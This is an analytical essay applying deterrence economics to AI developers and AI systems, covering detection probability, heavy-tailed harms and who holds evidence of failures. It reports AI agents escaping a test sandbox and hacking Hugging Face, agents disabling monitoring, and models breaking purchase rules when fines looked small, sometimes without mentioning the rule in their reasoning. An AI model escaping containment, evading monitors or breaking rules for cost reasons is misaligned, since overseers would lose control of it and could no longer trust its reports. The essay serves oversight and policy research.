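# Harm, detectability and evidence in models of AI enforcement: why the most damaging failures may be the hardest to detect

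## The basic model of law enforcement, applied to AI developers

The economic theory of law enforcement studies how the chance of getting caught and the size of the punishment affect whether people and companies break rules. Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham wrote about this in the eighteenth century. The subject then received little attention until 1968, when the economist Gary Becker gave it a mathematical form. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) count several hundred articles since then.

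The simplest versions of the theory assume that every violation does the same harm and is equally likely to be discovered. That may be a bad approximation for artificial intelligence. If inspectors are least likely to find the most damaging failures, a system of fines can look adequate on average and still do little about the worst cases. There are reasons to doubt this hypothesis, some of them in Becker's own data.

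AI also complicates the word "violator", because a *violation* can mean a developer's breach of a legal or internal safety duty, or an AI system's breach of its assigned rules. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke the limits of a test by escaping the isolated environment in which OpenAI was running them and hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California sued OpenAI in November, as Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The California Attorney General's Office said in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company had broken state law by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The two kinds of violation need separate treatment because an AI system, unlike a developer,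 cannot pay a fine, and because the developer is the suspect in the first kind of case but usually enforces the rules in the second.

### The violator's calculation

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to skip a safety test that the law requires. Skipping it brings the developer a gain *g* in time and money saved, and causes expected harm *h* to other people. With probability *p*, the authority finds out and imposes a fine *f*.

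If the authority finds out, the developer ends up with *g* − *f*. Otherwise it keeps all of *g*. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives

*p*(*g* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g* = *g* − *pf*

and the developer comes out ahead whenever *g* > *pf*. The product *pf* is the *expected sanction*. The requirement that it be at least as large as the gain is the *deterrence condition*. All of this assumes a violator who is neutral about risk, for whom a 10% chance of losing $10 million is exactly as bad as a certain loss of $1 million.

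How large should the fine be? The theory does not try to stop every violation, only those that do more harm than good. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a firm that can discharge a pollutant or pay to haul it to a waste site. If hauling costs more than the pollution would, society is better off with the discharge. To make the firm weigh the harm as if it were its own, the authority sets the expected sanction equal to the harm, *pf* = *h*, which gives

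*f* = *h*/*p*

*Public Enforcement of Law*, an earlier survey by Polinsky and Shavell (1998), gives the standard example of a $1,000 harm with a 25% chance of detection, for which the ideal fine is $4,000. If detection were certain, the fine would equal the harm, and it becomes a larger multiple of the harm as detection becomes less likely.

Counting a violator's gain as a benefit to society seems odd when the violation is serious, and some economists have objected to it. Leaving the gain out would be a reason for more deterrence. But the objection changes little for AI failures whose harm is far greater than anything a developer could gain, because a fine of *h*/*p* already deters them, as long as someone can pay it.

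The fine also doesn't have to match the formula exactly. Many safety duties only require a company to take a reasonable precaution, and a company that takes it owes nothing. If the precaution costs $700 and would prevent the $1,000 harm, then at a 25% chance of detection, the precaution costs less than the expected fine whenever the fine is above $2,800. A fine far above $4,000 also does no damage if courts make no mistakes, because the company can always avoid it by complying.

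### High fines, few inspections

Inspectors cost money, while a fine mostly just transfers it. If the state raises the $4,000 fine to $10,000 and cuts the detection probability from 25% to 10%, the expected sanction is still $1,000. The violator behaves as before, but the state pays for far fewer inspections. The state can then repeat the step. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968, concludes that when offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to push *p* arbitrarily close to zero and raise *f* to match.

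In practice, a violator's wealth limits the fine they can pay. Polinsky and Shavell write this wealth as *w*. Once the fine reaches *w*, the only way to raise the expected sanction is to catch more violators. If *w* is less than *h*/*p*, the harm divided by the probability of detection, the fine will deter too little at that level of detection. A failure that does $10 billion of damage and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of discovery calls for a fine of $1 trillion. Becker wrote that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds the offender's resources, and he took this to be the reason prison is the main punishment for serious felonies.

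Statutes often cap fines far below what an offender could pay. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted one violation per incident and per defendant, 80 incidents would come to $400,000. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that METR used about that much in computing credits to study the July attack alone. A court may count violations quite differently, and the state also wants restitution, profits and binding orders, which probably worry the company more.

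### A compliance game with numbers

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply a version of the deterrence condition to companies that handle personal data under India's data protection act. Their illustrative figures are in units of ten million rupees. Compliance costs 10 a year. A company that doesn't comply saves that 10 but risks a fine of 250, the legal maximum for failing to safeguard data, and a loss of reputation worth another 100. The probability that a breach occurs and the authority then detects and punishes it is 0.15.

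The expected cost of non-compliance is 0.15 × 350 = 52.5, more than five times the cost of complying, so the company complies. The break-even probability is 10/350, or about 0.029. Darapaneni and colleagues infer that the fines are large enough and that compliance depends on the regulator's capacity to detect violations.

The penalties deter a violation only if its joint probability is at least about 0.03. At a joint probability of 0.01, the expected cost of the violation is 3.5, less than the 10 the company saves, so a company following the same rule would commit the violation. To deter it at that probability, the fine and reputational loss together would have to reach 1,000, nearly three times their assumed level.

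An average can hide this. Imagine a company with ten safety duties, each costing 10 to honour and each carrying a possible loss of 350. Nine have a joint probability of about 0.166 and the tenth has 0.01. The average is still 0.15, so anyone who puts the average into the formula will predict full compliance. But the company will skip the tenth duty, because the expected loss from skipping it is only 3.5.

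Because the 0.15 is a product of two probabilities, deterrence can also fail simply because breaches are rare. If neglecting a safeguard leads to a breach in only one year out of fifty, the joint probability cannot exceed 0.02, however good detection is. The company's decision also doesn't depend on the amount of harm, so it faces the same choice whether the breach would expose a mailing list or shut down a hospital.

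Deterring violations is also different from preventing them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models countries that have agreed to restrain AI development and might secretly race ahead. In its main calibration, a 32% chance of detection in time is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds about 68% of the time. By the paper's formula, cutting that to 10% would take roughly six times the rate of findings. The deterrence condition is a sensible target for minor offences, but it looks too weak where one success could be catastrophic and some violators will miscalculate.

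### When the violator is an AI system

An AI system cannot pay a fine, but training can penalise bad behaviour by withholding reward. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies enforcement theory in this way, with one model solving tasks and another auditing it, and finds a counterintuitive result already known from inspection games. A larger penalty makes cheating less attractive to the solver, but the auditor then checks less often, which cancels the gain in compliance and leaves the rate of good behaviour dependent only on the auditor's payoffs.

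*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tests whether AI systems respond to *p* and *f*. Twelve language models acted as purchasing assistants for a fictional company and were told of an environmental rule on large purchases. For toner cartridges, the cheapest vendor that satisfied the rule charged $5,200 and the cheapest that violated it charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. In one condition, the prompt described an audit as unlikely and gave the fine as $2,400, so a buyer minimizing expected cost would break the rule.

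When the prompt stated the rule as a command with no penalty, Gemini 3 Flash complied in every trial. Its compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added a small, unlikely fine, and returned to 100% when the fine was large and likely. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied in every trial, both with the command alone and with the small fine. Models like these seem to treat the rule as simply binding, so the expected fine, *pf*, explains little of their behavior.

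The basic model doesn't predict the drop to 34%, because in that model introducing a small fine can only raise compliance. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a well-known study of daycare centres, where a fine for late pickups led to more of them because parents treated it as a price. A simpler explanation may be that when the prompt mentions no penalty, the chatbot's answer reflects a default assumption that breaking state law is expensive, and the stated $2,400 fine then lowers that estimate. Each condition had only 25 trials, but a fall of 66 points is much larger than chance would plausibly produce. The company would have had to pay the fine, even though the chatbot made the decision. A developer or employer can therefore violate the law because of a cost-benefit calculation that no person in the firm made.

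### What the model leaves out

The basic model represents everything about discovery with one number, *p*. *Detectability* is the value of *p* for a particular kind of violation, or the probability that someone finds it given a stated inspection effort. Three attributes of violations need separate attention.

The first is *harm*, the expected damage from one violation, measured in any common unit. Counting violations would give the same weight to a purchasing assistant ordering toner from the wrong vendor as to agents breaking into another company's servers.

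*Concealability* is how much a violator can lower the probability of discovery, and how few resources that takes. California's complaint against OpenAI says the company itself reported finding internally deployed agents that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). When hiding takes resources, fines can change how much violators hide. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) shows that a fine can increase the advantage of concealed cheating over open cheating.

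A violation's *evidentiary footprint* is the set of traces it leaves, including who holds them, how long they last and whether they identify the violator. In the toner experiment, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of 6,743 violations. In the other 4%, the model recommended the forbidden vendor on price, quality or delivery alone, so a reviewer reading only the reasoning would see an ordinary purchase. Two of the most compliant models, Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash, had the highest shares of these violations. The vendor's name would still be on the order and anyone could check its certification, so how easily an inspector could detect the violation depends on which record they read.

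The required fine is the harm, *h*, divided by the probability of detection, *p*, so it can vary widely between violations. A violation with a harm of $1 million and a detection probability of 25% requires a fine of $4 million. If the harm is $100 million and the probability is 1%, the required fine is $10 billion, which is 2,500 times as large for 100 times the harm. The claim that the worst failures are the hardest to detect means that *p* falls as *h* rises across kinds of violation, but the formula does not imply this.

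In Becker's data on ordinary crime, more damaging offences were more likely to end in conviction. In the United States in 1960, convictions amounted to about 58% of known murders and about 11% of known larcenies. Becker expected this on theoretical grounds, because society should spend more on catching offenders who do more damage. He also noted that robbery and rape are easier to solve than burglary because the victim can often identify the offender, a difference that comes from the evidence the crime leaves. His figures leave out unreported crimes. Still, anyone who argues that the most damaging AI failures are the hardest to detect has to explain why such a failure would resemble a burglary or an unreported crime more than a murder.

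### Who can find a violation

Detection depends partly on who is in a position to notice the harm. Victims can often identify a violator most easily, and Polinsky and Shavell use this to explain why private lawsuits can enforce contract and accident law, because the injured person usually knows who did it. Some AI harms fit this pattern. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes one of a cluster of cases over chatbot conversations and real-world violence. When victims cannot tell who or what injured them, or do not know that anything happened, the state has to detect the harm and find who caused it.

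Regulators have legal powers, but in the OpenAI case they acted late. The company announced the Hugging Face incident on July 21, and the subpoena described in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) came about ten weeks later. The subpoena was part of an investigation, the search for a cause and a culprit after a harm has become known. OpenAI was better placed than regulators to do the monitoring, which means checking for violations before anyone has reported one.

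Outside auditors can see more if the developer lets them in. METR sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, and a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. METR also said it knew that its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions and describes OpenAI as very forthcoming.

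Insiders may know of a problem long before any of these. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. If that is right, some people at the company knew of a problem, but the information was not passed on.

The developer runs the systems and keeps the logs, so when a failure shows up only in those logs, *p* depends less on the regulator's budget than on what the developer records and chooses to pass on. California says in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd loss-of-control incidents it acknowledged to investigators, and refused to give details of the full set. OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles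 it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

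## How rare, hidden failures can account for most of the harm

By California's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents. Those disclosures would cover nearly all the harm if the other 50 or so incidents were trivial, but less than half of it if one undisclosed incident was worse than all the others combined.

### A three-class example

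Suppose that in one year a developer and its AI systems commit 111 violations. Class A is 100 unsafe outputs that users see, each a violation by an AI system. Class B is ten safety tests that the developer skips or misreports. Class C is one failure of containment or security inside the company, which the developer fails to report despite a duty to do so. The numbers are illustrative, and the unit of harm is arbitrary.

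| Class | Violations | Harm each | Chance of detection | Total harm | Expected detections | Detected harm | Undetected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe outputs | 100 | 1 | 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| B: skipped or misreported tests | 10 | 30 | 0.3 | 300 | 3 | 90 | 210 |
| C: unreported containment or security failure | 1 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 950 |
| All | 111 | | | 1,400 | 83.05 | 220 | 1,180 |

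Inspectors find about 75% of the violations, but those violations cause only 220 of the 1,400 units of harm. The *harm-weighted detection rate*, the share of total harm that comes from detected violations, is therefore about 16%. Class C is a *tail failure*, a rare failure whose harm is far above the average, and it accounts for about 80% of the undetected harm.

These are averages over many such years, and no single year looks like them. In 19 years out of 20, the inspectors miss the class C failure, and the violations they find have an average harm of about 2, compared with a true average of 12.6. After five years, there is still a 77% chance that they have never found a class C failure, so they would have little reason from their own experience to worry about one.

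The result holds only if class C is hidden as well as harmful. If inspectors had a 95% chance of finding a class C violation, they would detect 80% of the harm, slightly more than the share of violations detected. Whether they should drop class A and spend all their time looking for class C depends on how much an extra inspection would improve the odds of detection.

Common harms can also dominate. If users saw 10,000 unsafe outputs in the year, class A would leave 2,000 units of harm undetected, more than twice as much as class C. Inspectors would then detect 80% of violations and 72% of the harm, so the simple count would be a decent guide. Common harms also dominate if tail failures are rare enough. With one class C failure every five years, its undetected harm averages 190 units a year, less than the 230 from the other two classes.

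Ten thousand unsafe outputs is a plausible number, and incident records can make a common harm look rare. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched a public database of AI incidents for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 12 matching entries for 2025. Some entries described many cases, so the 12 represented roughly 10,000 to 110,000 instances of harm, and counting entries alone would put this harm in the wrong class.

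### How strong the link has to be

The gap between the two detection rates comes from a negative correlation between harm and detection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far such a correlation distorts an average. Let *r* be the share of cases that enter the record, *σ* the standard deviation of the quantity across all cases, and *ρ* the correlation between a case's value and whether it enters the record. Then

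recorded mean − true mean = *ρ* × √((1 − *r*)/*r*) × *σ*

Meng developed this for surveys and other large datasets, but it is pure algebra and works for violations too. The harm-weighted detection rate equals *r* times the recorded mean, divided by the true mean *μ*. Combining the two gives

harm-weighted rate / detection rate = 1 + *ρ* × √((1 − *r*)/*r*) × *σ*/*μ*

In the three-class example, the standard deviation of harm is about 7.5 times the mean, and *ρ* is only −0.18. Although most people would call that correlation weak, it cuts the harm-weighted rate to about a fifth of the ordinary rate, because one violation does a thousand times as much harm as the typical one.

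If violations differ little in harm, rare, hidden failures can't account for most of it, however strongly harm and detectability are correlated. For example, if the standard deviation of harm is half the mean and inspectors find 75% of violations, they still detect 53% of the harm even when they miss the most harmful quarter. So the hypothesis that the worst failures are hidden matters only if those failures are also much worse than the others.

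### A continuous version

Real violations come in more than three sizes. Let *q*(*h*) be the true distribution of harm and *p*(*h*) the chance of detecting a violation with harm *h*. The distribution that inspectors observe is then

*q*(*h*) × *p*(*h*) / *r*

where *r* is again the overall detection rate, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the true distribution thinned out, more heavily wherever detection is less likely. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, illustrates the rule with skulls from ancient graves in Africa. Researchers could measure the capacity only of unbroken skulls, and the larger ones seem to have broken more often, so the average of the measured skulls was too low.

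The Pareto distribution is a common model for quantities with a few enormous values. If the smallest harm is 1, the chance that a violation does more harm than *h* is *h*^(−*α*), where *α* is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 1.5, violations ten times as harmful are about 32 times as rare, and the average harm is 3.

Now suppose *p*(*h*) = 1/*h*. Inspectors then find every violation with harm 1, a tenth of those with harm 10, and a thousandth of those with harm 1,000. Overall they find 60% of violations. Each violation, whatever its size, adds *h* × 1/*h* = 1 unit of detected harm on average. The true average harm is 3, so inspectors detect only a third of the total harm. The violations they find have an average harm of 1.67.

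Those records would also follow a Pareto distribution, with an index of 2.5 instead of 1.5, so their shape would not look wrong. An analyst who trusted them would expect one violation in 100,000 to cause harm greater than 100, but the true rate is one in 1,000. Rao's paper lists the opposite case, in which larger values are more likely to be recorded and the distribution also stays Pareto.

For other cases, let *p*(*h*) = *h*^(−*β*), where a larger *β* means that detection falls faster as harm rises. The detection rate is *α*/(*α* + *β*) and the harm-weighted rate is (*α* − 1)/(*α* + *β* − 1).

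| Tail index *α* | Weaker link (*β* = 0.5): violations detected | Weaker link: harm detected | Stronger link (*β* = 1): violations detected | Stronger link: harm detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (lighter tail) | 86% | 80% | 75% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 50% | 60% | 33% |
| 1.1 (heavier tail) | 69% | 17% | 52% | 9% |

Even the stronger link makes only a modest difference when the index is 3, but the weaker link is enough to hide most of the harm when the index is near 1. At 1 or below, the average harm is infinite unless disasters have a maximum size, in which case the harm-weighted rate depends on that maximum.

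### How heavy the tail might be

Research from 2026 makes it plausible that AI losses are heavy-tailed, but does not establish it. The most useful numbers come from cybersecurity, which overlaps with class C. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 events that each hit at least two organisations. The best-fitting power law has a tail index of about 0.74. This means that events ten times as large are only 5.5 times as rare, so each tenfold size range accounts for nearly twice as much total harm as the range below it.

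That would put cyber losses beyond the last row of the table, but the estimate is shaky. Henderson and colleagues measured size by the number of victims because the claims didn't give total economic losses. Two thinner-tailed alternatives fitted slightly better on average, but the difference was too small to choose between them.

Losses in decentralised finance, where software on a blockchain replaces banks and brokers, are also concentrated. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) reports that fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the losses that emergency intervention could have addressed. The paper also claims that the losses follow a power law, citing a goodness-of-fit test with a p-value below 0.001. A p-value that low normally counts against the fit, but the concentration of losses doesn't depend on the test.

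Records of AI incidents are harder to use because they mostly rank harm instead of measuring it. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), but the ratings don't show how much worse each step is than the one below it. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reports that 1,166 of the tracker's 1,498 incidents are rated 1 for direct financial harm and only 10 are rated 5. If each step meant ten times the harm, those 10 incidents would have caused about 86 times as much harm as the 1,166 combined. If each step only doubled the harm, the 1,166 would have caused about 7 times as much as the 10.

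*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) assigns numerical severity weights to incidents involving autonomous vehicles. The number of incidents had levelled off, while the severity-weighted total seemed to be rising. The rise fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a few cases could have produced it, since 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial".

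Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, see a similar divergence across AI as a whole. They estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025. Over roughly the same period, the most serious cases went from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. They warn that rare, severe events could come to account for most expected losses if developers and insurers do little to control them. They also say that their data on incident rates is too noisy to support strong conclusions. A handful of lawsuits is also weak evidence of how likely extreme losses are.

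Models with the same error rate can differ greatly in how severe their errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on 10,000 factual questions each and scored their errors on a scale from small imprecision to outright fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the answers wrong, but DeepSeek's errors reached further into the severe end of the scale. When Wang used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones, the prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models. None of the models had a distribution of error severity that followed a pure power law. The scale stops at fabrication, so it can't distinguish an invented date from an invented drug dose that kills someone.

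Apart from Wang's experiment, all of this evidence describes losses that somebody noticed. If the worst failures are the hardest to find, the true distribution of losses has a heavier tail than the recorded one. But if minor mishaps are more likely to go unrecorded, the records overstate the share of harm that comes from disasters.

### Why more harmful failures might be harder to find

Serious violations may be harder to detect partly because violators have more to gain from hiding them. Lowering the chance of detection by ten percentage points saves $100 in expected fines if the fine is $1,000, and $100 million if it is $1 billion. The second violator can justify paying for lawyers and careful log management. This incentive grows with harm only while penalties do too, and it applies only to violations the violator knows about. The statutory fine of $2,500 per violation that California is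 seeking would hardly justify the effort on its own, but the risk of losing customers or facing restrictions might.

Harm can also be linked to difficulty of detection when nobody is hiding anything, because people fix the faults they notice. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a one-line mistake in TRL, a widely used library for training language models. The mistake corrupted the calculations that update the model, but the training loss, the usual sign of progress, kept falling as it should. Nobody noticed the mistake until a contributor compared the code with the specification for another company's model. If it had crashed the program, somebody would probably have fixed it the same day. This is an example of a *silent failure*, which triggers no alarm when it happens and is found later by other means or not at all.

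If faults keep doing damage until somebody fixes them, the ones that are hard to notice do the most. Suppose a fault does one unit of harm per day and has a fixed chance *d* of being discovered each day. On average it lasts 1/*d* days and does 1/*d* units of harm. A fault with a 50% daily chance of discovery does 2 units of harm on average, and one with a 0.1% chance does 1,000. Harm is therefore inversely proportional to *d*, the same relationship as *p*(*h*) = 1/*h*. This assumes that all faults do the same damage per day, but a fault that did more would probably attract attention sooner.

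Harm can also occur long after the violation, when the logs are gone and the staff have left. Even when the harm is obvious, people may not connect it to its cause. Bajaj's example is Horizon, the accounting software that the UK Post Office used from 1999. It produced false discrepancies in local branches' accounts, and the Post Office treated the software's figures as correct, so more than 700 sub-postmasters, the people who ran the branches, were wrongly prosecuted. They knew about the discrepancies, but for years the official explanation was that they were to blame.

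### Why disasters might be easier to find

The obvious objection is that large disasters are easy to notice. In the well-understood case of road accidents, police and insurers hear about fatal crashes but often never learn about scraped bumpers. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) builds its method around this pattern. In its simulated example, a crash of average severity has a 50% chance of being recorded, and one half as severe has about a 12% chance. Inspectors whose records followed this pattern would detect a larger share of the harm than of the violations.

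News-based databases of AI incidents seem to have a similar bias. Mengesha and colleagues write that these databases over-represent acute, dramatic events relative to chronic, diffuse ones. Severe violations may also need more people and computing power, which leaves more traces and potential witnesses. Authorities also try harder to solve serious cases, as Becker argued about murder and larceny.

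These points are strong when the harm has already happened. But the harm in the three-class example is expected damage, and most violations with a high expected harm never cause a disaster. Suppose each class C failure has a 1% chance of doing 100,000 units of damage and otherwise does none. Its expected harm is still 1,000. If everybody notices the disaster and traces it to the violation, while inspectors find 5% of the failures that end quietly, the overall chance of detection is

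0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595

Detecting every disaster raises the detection rate for violations from 5% to about 6%. Over a long enough period, every catastrophe would come to light, but about 94% of the violations that risked one would not. Dangerous driving is a closer match than murder, since most dangerous driving ends without a crash, while every murder has a victim.

### Finding the violation before the harm

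A violation discovered after it causes harm can still be penalized, and the prospect of that penalty may deter the next violator. So for deterrence, *p* can include detection both before and after the harm. But preventing the harm from a violation that has already happened requires finding the violation before the harm occurs.

The two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose every class C failure does its 1,000 units of harm unless somebody stops it. Inspectors have a 5% chance of finding it beforehand, and if they miss it, investigators have a 90% chance of tracing the harm back to it. The total chance of detection is then about 90%, which raises the harm-weighted detection rate for all three classes from 16% to 77%, even if nothing changes for classes A and B. But early detection still prevents at most 5% of the harm from class C.

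Periodic inspections are more likely to miss problems that develop quickly, a weakness medical researchers know from cancer screening. *The screening mammography paradox* explains that screening finds tumours in proportion to how long they remain detectable before causing symptoms. Aggressive tumours grow faster, so they are more likely to appear and cause symptoms between two appointments, and doctors find them later as a result. *Use of population-based cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, found that cancers diagnosed between screenings in Europe were more often advanced or aggressive than those caught by screening.

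A developer that reviews its logs every 30 days has a 50% chance of catching a fault that is visible for 15 days before it does damage. If the fault is visible for only six hours, the chance is less than 1%, however careful the reviewer is. When an AI agent breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company, the warning period could easily be that short.

But harmful failures can also be slow. Horizon went wrong for years, and more frequent checks would have achieved little as long as the people doing them trusted its figures. Bajaj distinguishes failures that set off an alarm within minutes, failures that people discover within hours or days, and silent failures that take weeks or months to surface. Of 36 publicly verifiable incidents in Bajaj's collection, 53% were silent, though the collection could not include incidents that nobody ever discovered.

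## What evidence different AI failures leave behind

Hundreds of sub-postmasters could see Horizon's errors in their own accounts, but they couldn't inspect the software, which would have shown where the errors came from. So besides whether a failure leaves a trace, it matters who holds the trace, how long it lasts and whether it identifies the violator.

A penalty normally requires all four conditions to hold, so their chances multiply. If a violation has an 80% chance of leaving a trace, and each later condition holds 80% of the time when the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the violator holds the only trace and an investigator has a 5% chance of ever seeing it, the chance that all four hold can't exceed 5%, however good the forensic work.

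How long a trace needs to last depends on how soon somebody looks for it, so a retention policy that is fine for a sudden break-in can be nearly useless for a harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a developer deletes its logs after 90 days, and the delay before anyone looks follows an exponential distribution. The logs will still exist about 95% of the time if the average delay is 30 days, but only about 22% of the time if it is a year.

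### Who holds the evidence

| Failure | Main traces | Who holds them | How long they last | Do they identify the violator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful public output | The conversation | User and developer | Until both delete it | They identify the product, but rarely why it misbehaved |
| Misreported safety test | Raw results, drafts, staff memories | Developer | Until deletion, or until staff leave or forget | They identify the company, but not always who knew |
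| Failure of a model used only inside a company | Logs of the model's actions | Developer, and any outsider it harms | As long as the developer keeps logs | Yes, if the logs are intact |
| Theft of model weights | Access and network logs, the copy itself | Victim has the logs, thief has the copy | Logs expire, the copy need not | Often only an account or a machine |
| Prohibited large training run | Buildings, chips, electricity use | Suppliers, utilities, foreign governments | Years | They identify the site's owner, but not what the chips are computing |
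| Prohibited research | Notes, code, small experiments | The researchers | Until deletion | Yes, if anyone finds them |

Harmful public outputs are the easiest failures to document because the injured person often has a copy of the output. Boone reported that by November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over what ChatGPT had told people. Proving that a conversation caused an injury is harder than obtaining a copy of it. But a user who asked the chatbot for help with a crime has as much reason as anyone to delete the conversation.

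When a developer publishes a false safety score, only the developer has the raw results. Outsiders can repeat the test once the model is on sale, but a different result proves little if the developer has changed the model or its safeguards in the meantime.

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, copies them and leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. To detect the theft, the owner has to notice an odd login or an unusually large data transfer. Even then, the login may belong to an employee whose password someone else was using.

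A model used only inside the company that developed it has no customers to complain about it, so the developer holds all the evidence of a failure unless the failure harms an outsider. The same failure on a customer's computer could leave a second set of records with the customer. Internal failures can therefore be hard to detect even when they aren't especially harmful.

### Why data centres are visible and research is not

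Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could check compliance with an international ban on research that would bring superintelligence closer. Scher has co-written a draft of such an agreement. Progress in AI depends mostly on computing power, data and algorithms. Scher argues that data centres and chips are the only things a secret project needs that have much of a physical footprint.

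Research on algorithms needs few chips. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. Each of these took less than around 10²¹ arithmetic operations, which eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could finish in about four days. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train the largest Llama 3 model. An inspector might spot 16,000 chips from their electricity use, but eight fit in one server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small in the world.

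The other half of the innovations in the analysis needed more than eight chips. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some important innovations show their full benefit only at scale. A secret project to build a better model, rather than just write down ideas for one, would eventually need more computing power and become easier to detect. How much an inspector can learn by counting chips depends on how far research relies on large experiments, which is an open question.

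Most of the remaining evidence comes from people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could advance the frontier, which is few enough for an authority to interview many of them. Research is difficult, so people write down ideas and results, and investigators with a search warrant might find those notes. Some researchers might publish their work for ideological reasons. AI systems that do the research would change this, because they're easy to copy and harder to find than human experts, although monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections.

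### Nuclear tests and biological weapons

Arms control offers a similar contrast. A country can't test a nuclear bomb underground without producing some seismic signal. Stations in other countries record the signal, other governments hold the recordings, and the location usually shows who was responsible. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, was small, probably less than a kiloton, but stations around the world registered it. About two weeks later, a monitoring station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with the explosion.

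The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The convention had no inspection system, and a vaccine plant uses much of the same equipment as a weapons plant. Although tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, Western governments badly underestimated it until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described it.

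In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. But local pathologists kept tissue samples, which later showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1994, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues traced the outbreak to the facility by mapping where the victims had been.

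Sverdlovsk counts against the argument that disasters are easy to find. People in the city knew about the deaths, but for over a decade the government responsible for them also controlled most of the evidence about their cause. The case also shows that having many potential witnesses does not guarantee discovery. Biopreparat and its partners probably employed at least as many people as Scher estimates work in all of frontier AI research, yet it took more than fifteen years for a senior employee to reach the West and talk.

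A large training run is only partly like a nuclear test, because satellites can show the building but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or running a permitted chatbot. A fermenter is similarly ambiguous, since it could be making a vaccine or a weapon. Small-scale research is closer to the Soviet bioweapons programme, in that an inspector would probably need a defector like Pasechnik to find it.

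### When the evidence no longer exists

Sometimes a witness or search warrant won't help because the evidence no longer exists. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen when several AI agents process a case one after another. In its example, an insurer requires any application with three or more significant problems to go to a more senior decision-maker. The first agent finds four problems. One agent resolves an inconsistent address, another decides that a loss is a duplicate, and a third dismisses a measurement error as too small to matter. The agent that routes the application then sees only one problem and doesn't escalate the application.

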